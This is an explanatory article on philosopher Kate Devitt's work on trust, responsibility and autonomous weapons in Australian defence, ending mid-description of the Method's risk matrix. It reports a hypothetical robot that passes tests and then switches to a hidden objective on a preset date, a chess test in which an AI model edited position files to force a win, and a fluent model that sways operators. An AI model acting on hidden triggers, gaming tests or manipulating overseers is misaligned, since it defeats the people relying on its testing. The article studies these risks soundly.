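# Kate Devitt's work on trust, ethics and human-autonomy teaming in defence

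## Kate Devitt's career and the meaning of trust

Kate Devitt, who now uses the name S. Kate Conroy, is an Australian philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, much of it for military use. She is best known as lead author of *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2020), which she wrote with Michael Gan, Jason Scholz and Robert Bolia. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) released this technical report (the Method) in February 2021. It grew out of a workshop in Canberra and offers questions and planning tools to people who build or buy military AI. One of its main subjects is trust, including when an operator or a commander should rely on a machine that chooses some of its own actions. Devitt had proposed a way of thinking about this in a 2018 book chapter, before she joined Defence, and she and her co-authors returned to it in the Method.

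### Career

Devitt trained in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and justified belief. She earned her first degree at the University of Melbourne and a PhD at Rutgers University in 2013, according to her staff biography at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT). She was a research fellow at QUT in 2017 and 2018 and worked on decisions under uncertainty. One project gave cotton growers an interactive tool for comparing weed-control strategies when the season's temperature and rainfall are unknown. Another produced BetterBeliefs, an online platform where people propose claims, add evidence and vote. Devitt later brought it to the Canberra workshop.

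In November 2018 Devitt joined DSTG, the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence. She worked there until 2021 as a "Social & Ethical Robotic Researcher" in a group that studies human factors, meaning how people perceive things and make decisions when they work with machines. From 2020 to 2023 she was also Chief Scientist of Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS), a publicly funded defence research centre that works with companies, universities and government to build Australian capability in robotics and AI. She led its work on ethics, law and assurance (the evidence that a system is fit to use).

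Devitt then worked for the Queensland Government on AI safety and assurance. ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, lists her in that job as "Dr S. Kate Conroy (née Devitt)", with a concurrent role in the Royal Australian Air Force. By August 2025 she was a wing commander and the Air Force's Responsible AI Lead, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). The article reports on an exercise in which an AI assistant ran live on a P-8A Poseidon maritime patrol aircraft. Devitt called the AI "a helper, not a decider". The QUT Centre for Robotics also lists her as an adjunct professor.

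Devitt started as the first general manager of the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026, according to ABC News (2026). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which houses the institute, confirmed the appointment but gave her title as "general manager, AI governance". Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, has since named her as the institute's leader in a 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, and a speaker biography at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) gives the same post. She keeps her Air Force role, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute* (2026). The institute's *About us* page lists its goals as testing new AI models, supporting regulators, and shaping AI development and international governance in Australia's interests.

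### Human-autonomy teams and calibrated trust

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses some of its actions without a person directing each one. In the chapter *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Devitt (2018) contrasts such machines with automated ones, which follow largely predetermined steps, as a clockwork doll does. An autonomous system learns and adapts, so its behaviour becomes harder to predict over time.

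People and autonomous systems that share a task and depend on each other's work form a human-autonomy team, though the word "team" is disputed. In *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), researchers at Johns Hopkins and Northeastern universities complain that engineers apply it to any collection of people and robots. In the stricter sense, a team has a common goal, distinct roles and members who adapt to one another. The researchers also describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a person or an autonomous system, as either a teammate or a tool to direct. Participants in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task, and sent them as often to the machine as to the person. But they acknowledged messages and commented on performance only when the partner was human.

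Such a team works badly if its human members rely on the machine too much or too little. Devitt cites research on offshore drilling in which some operators stopped supervising the autonomous system because other tasks competed for their attention, while others ignored it and made worse decisions alone. The remedy is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system performs in a given situation.

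Calibration is hard, partly because, as Devitt and colleagues warn, new users see a machine working reliably and never learn its limits. A machine that reports its own confidence may help, but they note that the report would have to cover both the probability that the system has put an object in the right category and whether its model contains the right category at all. The usual output of a neural network does not cover the second. A classifier trained only on "tank" and "truck" must divide its probability between them even when the camera shows a tractor, and it may report a high figure for "truck". An operator who trusts that figure will then rely on the system where it is least reliable.

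Trust here means a person's attitude of reliance, and trustworthiness is what makes that reliance warranted. Devitt defines the terms slightly differently. She describes trust as a state in which people make themselves vulnerable because they are confident that others will not exploit them, and trustworthiness as a property that engenders trust. Taken literally, the second definition would make a successful swindler trustworthy, but a later example in the chapter rules out that reading.

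Devitt's example adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen so far supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", so past observations alone give no reason to prefer one claim over the other. Devitt imagines programmers who build a robot on this pattern. It passes hundreds of live tests and thousands of simulated ones, then switches to a hidden objective on a date its makers chose in advance. Devitt calls the robot untrustworthy even though everyone trusted it. Anyone who relies on a robot therefore needs some grounds for confidence in the people who built it, as well as evidence of good past performance.

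### Competence and integrity

Devitt found a place for both in management research, which studies trust in organisations as well as in individuals. The model she took from it has two components. Competence consists of skills, reliability and experience; integrity consists of motives, honesty and character. In symbols, trust T is a function of competence C and integrity I:

T = f(C, I)

Devitt does not specify f, so the formula shows what trust depends on but not how much honesty makes up for a given loss of skill.

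A reviewer of the chapter objected that reliability does not belong on the list, because skills and experience produce competence whereas reliability is only a sign of it. Devitt replied with the example of a skilled and experienced carpenter who stops doing dependable work when his life falls apart after a divorce. He keeps his skills and experience but loses his competence, so Devitt concluded that reliability must be a separate ingredient. The example shows that reliability can vary independently of the other two, but this does not fully answer the reviewer, since a sign can vary independently too. Devitt concedes that the model needs much more work.

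Between people, one breach of integrity can end trust in a way that one incompetent act does not. People also generalise from a breach of integrity, so a colleague who lies about expenses comes under suspicion in other matters, but bad cooking doesn't raise the same suspicion. Devitt suggests that a single error of competence can do the same damage to trust in a machine. She points to the uncertainty that followed the first death in a Tesla on autopilot, although human drivers make fatal errors of perception all the time.

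Devitt proposes that, with integrity held constant, trust rises as a machine approaches human ability, peaks there, and falls as the machine becomes too good for people to follow. Her example is a very strong move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which he could not make sense of at the time. She then imagines a similar program commanding a platoon and sending soldiers somewhere that seems to put civilians at needless risk. She argues that the soldiers ought not to trust it, even if it is in fact the better commander. Her argument conflates two claims. The first, that people do withdraw trust from machines they cannot follow, is a prediction that she says needs empirical testing. The second, that soldiers should do so, is about justification and rests on their duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, which they can hardly fulfil if they cannot understand the reasons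 for an order.

Trustworthiness also depends on the stakes. A fruit-picking robot that drops one capsicum in ten may be good enough for a farm, but the same gripping software would be unacceptable in a robot that lifts children out of a boat. Devitt treats trustworthiness as relational, like tallness, so a system can be trustworthy for one group of people and one task but not for others.

The evidence for the two components is indirect. The studies Devitt cites for them deal with contracts between firms and with how people repair trust by apology or denial. They suggest that people judge each other, and each other's companies, by these components, but they do not establish whether people judge machines the same way. Devitt presents the model as the start of an investigation.

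Devitt and colleagues reuse this account of trust in the Method, but shift the emphasis by attributing competence and integrity to a "human-AI system", the machine together with the people around it. Such a system gains skill when its operators train, reliability when engineers test it better, and experience when it learns from more data. They illustrate the components with two cases in which one component is present without another.

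A human driver may be honest and conscientious and yet drive less well than a self-driving car. A passenger might trust the driver for their integrity or the car for its competence, so the question "which do you trust more?" can have no single answer. The model does not help the passenger choose, because it assigns no weights to integrity and competence. For a journey across town, most people would presumably choose whichever was less likely to crash, whatever they thought of the driver's character.

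The other case is Google Maps. People follow its directions without knowing how its algorithms work, and many doubt that Google will use their data well. They trust the company to be good at mapping but not with the power that their information gives it. The model is useful here because it explains how a person can sensibly rely on a product while distrusting its maker. A military buyer might likewise accept a supplier's navigation software but refuse to let it send data back to the supplier.

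### Trust and mere reliability

An old philosophical objection holds that people can rely on machines but not trust them. People rely on a shelf to hold their books, in an example Devitt credits to the philosopher Katherine Hawley, but it would be odd to say that they trust the shelf. Trust in the full sense is for someone who can let others down and apologise for it. An autonomous system is much more complicated than a shelf, but Devitt acknowledges that it has no intrinsic care for people and no wish to protect its reputation. If so, it can only be reliable or unreliable, and calling it trustworthy only means that it is reliable.

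*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* also argues that trust between people does not carry over directly to machines, and that designers who borrow the word "trust" create false expectations of what a machine can do. According to the paper, they usually leave out vulnerability, which engineers replace with risk or uncertainty, which they can express as a probability. But a teammate's failure has personal consequences for the people who depended on it, including worry and disappointment, and the machine feels none of this. The paper recommends that researchers keep track of what the vocabulary loses when they apply it to machines, though it does not propose banning it.

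Devitt suggests in the chapter that integrity, in the sense of honesty and good motives, may be a requirement for the engineers, designers and companies behind a system, and perhaps not for the system itself. No single operator can vouch for every part of a complex machine. For example, the person who checks the sensors on a survey drone may be unable to evaluate the map it produces. Trust therefore has to depend on groups whose word others have reason to accept, such as regulators, manufacturers and operating crews. Devitt and colleagues are firmer about integrity in the Method, where they write that "systems do not have intrinsic integrity" and that a system's actions reflect the integrity, or lack of it, in the human-AI teams and systems around it.

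This answers part of the objection by giving trust a proper object, since a manufacturer can make a promise, break it and deserve blame. It also connects integrity with calibration. An operator cannot test a system in every condition and has to depend on the maker's account of where it fails. If the maker conceals a weakness, even an attentive operator will have the wrong level of confidence. Honest makers would also not build Devitt's robot with the hidden date.

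The reply concedes nearly all of the objector's point about the machine itself. Once integrity is assigned to the people, the machine has only competence, which is close to what the objector meant by reliability. This creates a problem for the map example. If competence alone is enough for trust, then trusting the map is just relying on it. If trust also needs integrity, many users of the map do not trust it at all. The Method is inconsistent on this point. It says that users trust Google's mapping, but refers only to reliance when describing forces who plan around the predictable flight path of an enemy drone.

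The makers' integrity also becomes a weaker guide to a machine's conduct as machines learn more for themselves. Charlton described a test in which researchers set leading AI models to play against a powerful chess program. One model, in a losing position, altered the files that stored the positions of the pieces and so forced its opponent to resign. Nobody had told it to cheat, and the behaviour came from training rather than from dishonesty among the developers. Devitt described a version of this problem in 2018, when she wrote that a trustworthy team may build a new system without enough evidence that it will operate safely. A supplier's good character gives an operator reason to believe the supplier's test results, but it does not replace testing.

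## Arguments about knowledge and responsibility in the use of autonomous weapons

A weapon can pass its tests and still identify a particular target correctly only by luck. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) asks what a weapon and its operators would need, beyond a correct answer, to know what they were aiming at. In later work, she asks who should be held responsible when such a weapon kills civilians.

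### When a belief about a target is justified

Devitt starts from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A soldier knows that a person is a civilian if this is true, the soldier believes it, and the soldier has good reason to believe it. Suppose the soldier sees the person getting help from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, and concludes that they are a civilian. The conclusion may be true, but MSF also helps fighters, so its help is not a good reason to believe it.

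A true belief held for good reasons may still not be knowledge. Devitt describes a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building that is a lawful target. A surveillance feed with a good record shows people walking in front of it. An enemy has taken over the feed and is sending false data, but by coincidence real civilians are walking past. The soldier's belief that civilians are there is true and, given the feed's record, justified. Yet the soldier does not know it, because the feed would have shown them even if the street had been empty. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who made them famous in 1963.

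In this case, luck protects people. But suppose the enemy sends pictures of an empty street, and the street happens to be empty that day. The soldier fires, no civilian dies, and anyone who reviews only the outcome would record a success. If the street is crowded the next day, the same feed could lead the soldier to kill the people there.

Devitt's remedy combines two theories. One is the philosopher Ernest Sosa's version of virtue epistemology, in which a belief is judged as one might judge an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and "apt" if it hits because of the archer's skill. If a gust of wind blows a stray arrow into the bullseye, the shot is accurate but not apt. The tank soldier's belief is likewise true but not apt. Aptness gives a more precise meaning to competence, one of the two components of trust in Devitt's 2018 chapter. Sosa also distinguishes "animal"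 knowledge, which is apt belief without reflection, from "reflective" knowledge, which includes an understanding of where the belief came from.

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree, from 0 to 1, which should change with the evidence. Some invented figures show what this adds in the tank example. Suppose civilians are in front of the building a tenth of the time. An honest feed shows civilians 95% of the time when they are there and 5% of the time when they are not. When the feed shows civilians, the probability that they are there is

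(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

If there is also a one-in-five chance that an enemy controls the feed and always shows civilians, the probability falls to about 0.31. This lower probability is a reason for a system that allows for deception to look for a second source. But somebody has to supply the one-in-five estimate, which cannot be inferred from the feed.

Devitt favours a design in which a drone acts on probabilities when the risk is low, as in navigation, but must have reflective knowledge, with human input, before it uses lethal force. She intends the design to help with the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Modern AI makes these reviews difficult because even its developers often cannot explain a particular decision. Devitt responds that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody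 can explain how it works. Reviewers would therefore treat target recognition as a skill, test it in many simulated situations and find out where it fails.

Devitt's example of a reliable system is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. Its criteria include whether an object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits. She calls this safe because she thinks only weapons could meet the criteria, but a friendly aircraft on the wrong course might meet them too. She expects people to demand much more competence from a machine than from a soldier, since one fault could recur in thousands of copies.

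The weakest premise is that a machine can detect when it has left the conditions in which it is competent. A drone will not become more cautious in response to a false feed it cannot detect. Devitt lists the classification of camera images among the low-risk actions, although a decision to attack depends on it. If the drone has only probable grounds for classifying an object as a military truck, reflection alone will not turn those grounds into knowledge. Her example of the combined design, the Tomahawk cruise missile, avoids this difficulty because it corrects its course towards a target people have already chosen.

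### Bad, mad and cooked personnel

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022), published as a chapter in 2024, argues that people deserve blame for a civilian's death if their faulty action caused it or contributed significantly to it. The fault may be deliberate, reckless (they foresaw harm and did nothing to prevent it) or negligent (they did not consider harm that was probable). Devitt also requires that they understood the situation, were able to act rightly and made the decision freely. She does not accept ignorance as an excuse if they brought it on themselves.

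According to the political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt uses, militaries tend to explain civilian deaths by pointing to a few "bad apples" or "mad apples". Bad apples know the rules and deliberately break them. Mad apples have lost the ability to judge what they ought to do, so they are less responsible or not responsible. Devitt adds "cooked" apples, conscientious soldiers whom the military has put in situations where they cannot make good decisions, for instance because software steers them towards accepting the targets it selects.

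Her definition of "cooked" changes. In this chapter it covers people who suffer undeserved blame or moral injury, the psychological harm of taking part in something that violates one's conscience. In a 2023 chapter she writes that cooked soldiers are not responsible, because they have lost their awareness, freedom and ability to act. A drone pilot who freely chose a strike and later suffered moral injury would be cooked in the first sense but not the second.

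The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an operator takes undeserved blame for the failure of a whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt's main example is an experimental Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The software classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, changed the classification to "other" at 1.5 seconds, and sounded an alert at 0.2 seconds. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining operator was looking at her phone, and criminal blame fell on her and not on the company.

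Devitt considers the operator "cooked", because people who watch a machine that rarely fails stop paying attention. Studies of radar operators had already shown that they missed more signals the longer they kept watch, so Uber should have planned for this. But Devitt's own conditions do not excuse the operator, because she could have watched the road and nobody forced her to use a phone. It is more plausible that both she and the company were at fault. On that view, an operator in a crumple zone takes an unfair share of the blame but can still be partly at fault.

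Devitt's military example is the American attack on an MSF hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, but Devitt objects that nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. The twelve included a general, so discipline extended beyond the aircrew. An AI did not select a military target in either case, so both support her argument only by analogy.

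Operators can also feel too much responsibility. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6% of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, and suggests that AI could limit how much disturbing footage each person sees. This conflicts with her requirement that responsible people understand the situation, because an operator who sees less of the damage may know less about what the strikes do.

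To find such risks before a system goes into use, Devitt proposes new questions for the critical decision method, an interview technique for reconstructing how people made a decision. Interviewers would ask operators when they felt responsible, capable and free to use their own judgement. She also adapts a workplace safety scorecard from New South Wales. One of her military examples is a surveillance tool built to spot passing civilians but used by someone else to target everyone in the area.

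However, the questions record operators' feelings, which can be misleading. Devitt warns that a fluent language model may persuade operators to agree with it while seeming to reason with them. These operators might still report a strong sense of control, so testers would also need to check behaviour, perhaps by inserting bad recommendations and counting how many the operators reject.

Devitt concludes that militaries themselves deserve blame because she accepts Crawford's premise that an organisation can be a moral agent. Sceptics reply that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, accepts that formal organisations can be moral agents but argues that current machines cannot, because they lack "reflexive autonomy". Even if the sceptics are right, much of Devitt's practical case still holds, since investigators can blame the individuals who reduced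 the size of a crew or changed a safety setting.

### Orders given in advance

Blaming the operator on duty makes least sense when nobody on duty could have intervened. Cyber defences act faster than people can follow, while an uncrewed vessel may spend long periods at sea doing almost nothing. In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) argues that responsibility requires informed deliberation, which people cannot manage at machine speed. But people can be responsible for results that come much later, as a gardener is for a harvest six months after planting. She therefore proposes that commanders deliberate in advance and record what they authorise, so that they can be responsible for what a machine does while it is out of contact.

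The record would be an "advance control directive", which Devitt models on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A control directive would describe the system and its vulnerabilities, the conditions it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance of risk, and who is responsible for which functions. Before signing, the commander would work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. The simulations would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until a person could follow their decisions. Devitt argues that any justified use of an autonomous weapon ought to have a directive, but does not claim that having one is enough to justify the use.

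Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. She reports a wealth of evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses develop in ways nobody discussed. She replies that militaries can restrict a machine to a few functions and that, unlike a patient, it will not change its mind. That helps in cases the directive covers, but strict obedience is the problem in a case nobody foresaw. A relative or doctor can interpret a patient's wishes in a new situation, but these directives are for machines that nobody can contact. The analogy is also weak because patients consent to the treatment of their own bodies, whereas commanders authorise harm to people who have not consented to it.

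A commander might order a torpedo to disable a particular warship, which then stops after the launch to rescue survivors from another vessel. The commander need not have foreseen the rescue if the directive requires the torpedo to abort whenever the scene matches no authorised scenario. Such a rule can cover many unforeseen changes, but only if the torpedo's sensors detect them, and they may not detect people in the water. Aborting can also do harm. A defensive system that holds fire may let a missile through, and Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its location to help a stranded boat.

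Under Devitt's conditions, people are not responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. A directive therefore cannot make a commander responsible for every death the weapon causes, but it can make them responsible for sending a weapon without a safe default into a place where surprises were likely. This is less than Devitt hopes for, but the directive would still show investigators what the commander had considered. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) cautions that traceability does not guarantee accountability, because a file can be signed without anyone having to answer for its contents.

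The directive could create a new crumple zone, because many specialists would contribute to it but only one commander would sign it. Devitt wants a particular person to be answerable because war is a political act and other states need to know who is responsible for it. She also holds that commanders who received only part of the relevant information did not decide freely. To apply that rule, an inquiry would have to examine what the specialists told the commander as well as who signed. The International Committee of the Red Cross would not accept a directive as a substitute for supervision. It wants people to be able to intervene in time and a ban on autonomous weapons that target human beings.

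### Weapons as extensions of human will

Devitt answered such critics in October 2024 at an international Red Cross and Red Crescent conference. In her remarks, which she published as Conroy (2024), *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, she traces the horror of these weapons to three fears: that machines will have their own ideas about whom to harm (the "machine mind"), that humans will have no part in the decision (the "missing human"), and that machines will know too little to decide well (the "inadequate machine").

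Her reply to the first fear is that people design and control these machines, and that no organisation wants a weapon it cannot control. Her reply to the second is that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires commanders to understand a weapon well enough to answer for its use. Commanders may fail in that duty, however. She takes the third fear more seriously and warns against the defence industry's hype, but she blames inadequate machines on the people who build and test them. She concludes that autonomous weapons are "extensions of human will", and that if they are monstrous, "it is us who are the monsters".

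She also doubts that regulators can prevent much harm by demanding predictability. People disagree about how predictable a weapon must be, and in her view some of the worst AI-enabled harms to civilians in current wars were carefully planned, with the AI doing exactly what its users asked. These cases show that a predictable weapon can still do terrible things, but not that regulators can ignore unpredictable ones. Devitt herself wrote in 2021 that whether a weapon passes an Article 36 review depends partly on how predictably it acts.

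A Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 tests the claim about human will. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a report for The New York Times, Kramer (2026) writes that operators programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, the drone selected its exact target without them, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. It crashed into a wall and exploded, killing three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

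The drones that investigators recovered in the city had no antennas and carried Nvidia minicomputers. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs, but the account of how the drone selected its target comes from Ukrainian officials and drone experts. The drone may not have been the first autonomous weapon to kill. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024.

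In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) writes that the drones in Zaporizhzhia were "completely beyond the control" of their operators. Kramer's report supports the narrower claim that the operators presumably could not steer or recall the drones. They had still chosen the place, and somebody had chosen the kind of object to hit. To that extent Devitt is right, and the attack did not require a machine with a mind. Moffett, who also calls AI "just a tool", thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime.

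The crash itself is harder to describe as an extension of anyone's will, because the drone was not doing what people wanted when it hit the wall. The phrase could still apply if it means only that people remain responsible for whatever the weapon does. That is a reasonable moral claim, but it rests on what they could foresee rather than what they willed. Anyone who sends an armed drone to a petrol station in a city can foresee civilian deaths. By Devitt's definition, they are reckless if they do nothing to prevent those deaths, whatever they hoped the drone would hit.

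Devitt's fear of inadequate machines applies to the crash, while the absence of a human was a problem in the final approach, when nobody could call the drone off as people ran for shelter. The drone made decisions within limits that people had set, unlike the patrol aircraft's AI assistant, which Devitt called a helper. Its instructions resembled a crude advance control directive because they specified a destination and a class of target, but they apparently included no safeguard for civilians. A proper directive would also have recorded who approved the mission, though that would help investigators only if Russia let them read it.

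Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks debates of this kind are too narrow. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she argues that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on compliance with the law, although what is lawful is not always ethical. She would ask instead whether present actions are likely to lead to a more violent future. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects as human beings rather than data points. She had already argued in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) that ethics is disappearing from militaries as AI becomes part of their basic infrastructure.

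The criticism is only partly fair to Devitt. She told the Red Cross conference that lawful weapons can have horrifying effects, and called for investment in civilian protection far beyond what the law requires. But she also said that many of the ethical concerns would go away if developers made sure their weapons could be used lawfully. Her proposals mostly concern how to use autonomous weapons well, and leave open whether states should have them.

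Schwarz's question matters most for the control directives. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to be laborious, but she expects militaries to then build up a library of documents they can update and reuse. Each deployment would then take less work to approve. If this led armed forces to use the weapons more often, total harm could rise even if every use was lawful and well documented. Schwarz's question offers little guidance to a commander who already has the weapon, but governments can act on it when they decide what to permit. According to Moffett, more than 70 states in September 2026 supported moving forward with negotiations on a treaty to prohibit such weapons.

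## The 2019 workshop and the method it produced

Devitt's case for advance control directives rests on her own philosophical argument, but she and her co-authors drew the Method from claims that other people proposed and voted on at a workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. The 104 participants came from 45 organisations, including the armed forces, weapons manufacturers, universities and the International Committee of the Red Cross. DSTG and TAS ran the event with Plan Jericho, the Air Force's innovation programme.

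### Collecting claims and evidence

Participants sat at eight tables, each with its own military context. Four contexts concerned combat: the use of weapons, protection against threats, support for deployed troops, and understanding a situation. Three concerned work away from the front: personnel, logistics and business processes. The last table covered any other context. The organisers chose this range so that autonomous weapons would not crowd out other topics. They left out command because it overlaps with the other contexts, although Devitt and colleagues acknowledge significant evidence that AI will affect command most.

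Speakers briefed the groups on military decisions, human factors and existing principles for ethical AI. After each briefing, the groups looked for an ethical problem in their context, searched for evidence online and entered hypotheses on BetterBeliefs. A hypothesis was a simple claim that a reasonable person could accept or reject. The organisers' example was that only dogs should be allowed in aircraft cabins as companion animals. Other users could vote for or against a claim, add links that supported or refuted it, and rate each link out of five stars. The organisers encouraged people to enter claims they doubted or rejected, and kept the platform open until 31 August.

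They worked online because, in earlier uses of the platform, people low in an organisation's hierarchy had produced more ideas, and won more support for those ideas, than their superiors. In an ordinary meeting, the most dominant people can steer the conversation.

The theoretical reason comes from Bayesian epistemology, which recommends diverse contributors and independent evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a study then triples the odds in its favour, raising its probability to 75%. A second, independent study of the same strength would raise it to 90%, but a news article about the first study should leave it at 75%. BetterBeliefs scores evidence by its quantity and star ratings, so it could count both the study and the article.

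Devitt, Pearce and colleagues (2021) also appeal to the Condorcet jury theorem in *A Bayesian social platform for inclusive and evidence-based decision making*. If 11 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time, but this falls to about 25% if each person's chance is only 40%. Diversity helps because people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistake.

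The workshop met these conditions only in part. Participants discussed their claims at shared tables, and BetterBeliefs displays how well each claim is doing while people are still voting. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer and that voters are more likely than not to find it. That is plausible when experts judge whether operators ignore frequent alarms, but less obvious when they judge who should be held responsible for a machine's mistake. A high vote on a question of responsibility therefore mainly shows that the voters agreed.

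### From 84 hypotheses to 20 topics

Of the 104 participants, 56 used the platform. They added 84 hypotheses and 227 items of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. A hypothesis had to pass four tests to become a basis for the Method's topics:

- a weight of evidence above 7, on a scale with no upper limit
- a degree of belief above 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1
- more than 2 items of evidence
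- more than 11 contributors

The platform's designers have not published their statistical methods, but the sample results in their paper fit a standard Bayesian formula for the degree of belief:

(votes in favour + 1) / (all votes + 2)

In an invented example, 14 people vote on the hypothesis "An AI should never order ammunition without a person's approval." Twelve vote for it and two against, which gives a degree of belief of 13/16, or about 0.81. The group adds three items of evidence, the platform calculates a weight of 7.6, and the hypothesis passes. If one supporter had voted against it, the degree of belief would have been 0.75 and the hypothesis would have failed.

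Real hypotheses received an average of about 11 votes and 2.7 items of evidence, so a typical one was close to the minimum for both. One vote or one extra link could therefore decide whether a hypothesis went forward.

The filter also worked against controversial claims. Refuting evidence cancels supporting evidence in the score, so a claim with strong evidence on both sides scores near zero, about the same as a claim with no evidence. A military may need advice most on these contested claims. Devitt and colleagues recognise in their paper on the platform that controversy is useful information for a decision-maker, but the Method defers study of the hypotheses that failed.

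Whoever runs a BetterBeliefs exercise sets the thresholds and may consider how many ideas would pass. Higher thresholds make sense for costly or risky decisions. In the Method, Devitt and colleagues do not explain why they chose these values or report how many of the 84 hypotheses passed.

They combined the successful hypotheses with advice from Defence and TAS and with existing ethical frameworks. This produced 20 topics, which they grouped into five facets, each with its own question.

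| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for what an AI does? | Command; education |
| Governance | How do people control it? | Transparency; confidence; human factors; scope; effectiveness; integration; resilience |
| Trust | How can people trust it? | Safety; test and evaluation; misuse and risks; supply chain; sovereign capability; data subjects; authority pathway (help for commanders' decisions) |
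| Law | How can armed forces use it lawfully? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What record is there of its actions? | Accountability; explainability |

Some of the topics have little to do with weapons. "Data subjects", for example, includes the worry that software could combine anonymous staff surveys with personnel records and work out who made a critical comment. "Sovereign capability" is about Australia's dependence on foreign suppliers.

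The law facet is the most specifically military, and *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* finds no equivalent in the other frameworks it compares. One idea under this facet is a weapon that recognises a red cross and diverts a strike from a hospital. An enemy could exploit such a weapon by putting false symbols on military targets, so the paper says designers should plan for deception. Participants also suggested that uncrewed aircraft could help to calm a conflict, because shooting one down kills nobody. The paper cites Donald Trump's decision in June 2019 to call off a strike on Iran, which had shot down an American drone. Trump said that killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate. The same reasoning might also make governments more willing to send drones into disputed airspace.

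### People and machines deciding together

Much of the governance facet concerns human-autonomy teams. Research cited in the Method suggests that some information about what the machine is doing and why improves operators' grasp of the situation and reduces their workload, but that too much makes them perform worse. An operator with seconds to act needs less detail than a lawyer who reviews the decision a month later. Explanations can also make people less sceptical, and so more likely to accept a wrong answer.

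Confidence scores have similar problems. If a machine reports 65% confidence, the operator needs to know what the figure measures and which part of the decision it covers. Suppose a system identifies an aircraft, predicts its course and judges whether it is hostile, with a 90% chance of being right at each step. If errors at the three steps are independent, the chance that all three answers are right is about 73%. An operator who sees a single figure of 90% will trust the system too much. The paper raises the possibility of reporting confidence at every level, but this could again give the operator too much information.

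Leaving the final decision to a person does not guarantee safety either. Some defensive systems have to react faster than people can, and a complex machine can confuse its operators even when they have plenty of time. People are still more flexible than AI in situations that nobody planned for, so the authors do not recommend removing them, but want designers to work out where human judgement helps.

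Their main example of a human error is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Computer records showed a civilian transponder signal, yet some of the crew remembered a military one. They reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. The airliner had taken off 20 minutes late and did not answer the ship's calls. Iranian speedboats were attacking the Vincennes at the time, so its commander had some reason to expect a coordinated attack.

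Devitt and colleagues suggest that AI might have prevented the disaster by combining the sources and showing the commander how likely it was that the aircraft was civilian. They concede there may not have been time to compare several scenarios. But the ship's computers already had the correct signal, and the crew did not act on it. A better display might have helped, but a frightened crew could have ignored it too. An AI that gave weight to the late departure, the silence and the speedboats might even have reached the same conclusion as the commander. The case is stronger evidence for testing crews and machines together under pressure than for adding AI.

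### The checklist, the risk matrix and the LEAPP

The workshop organisers developed three tools for putting these concerns into practice. The first is a checklist with six parts. Imagine that a company is building an AI to help warship crews identify approaching aircraft. Its developers would have to:

1. Describe the military context, in this case a ship in busy airspace that may come under attack.
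2. Explain what kinds of decisions the AI supports, such as whether to treat an aircraft as civilian.
3. Explain how the AI works with its operators and what prevents misuse.
4. Explain which ethical frameworks they are using.
5. Employ experts in fields such as law, military ethics and human factors.
6. Verify and validate the system, which means checking that it meets its specification and that it suits its purpose.

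The second tool, the risk matrix, turns these answers into tasks. Each row covers one activity and has eight columns. A row for the imagined project might contain the following entries:

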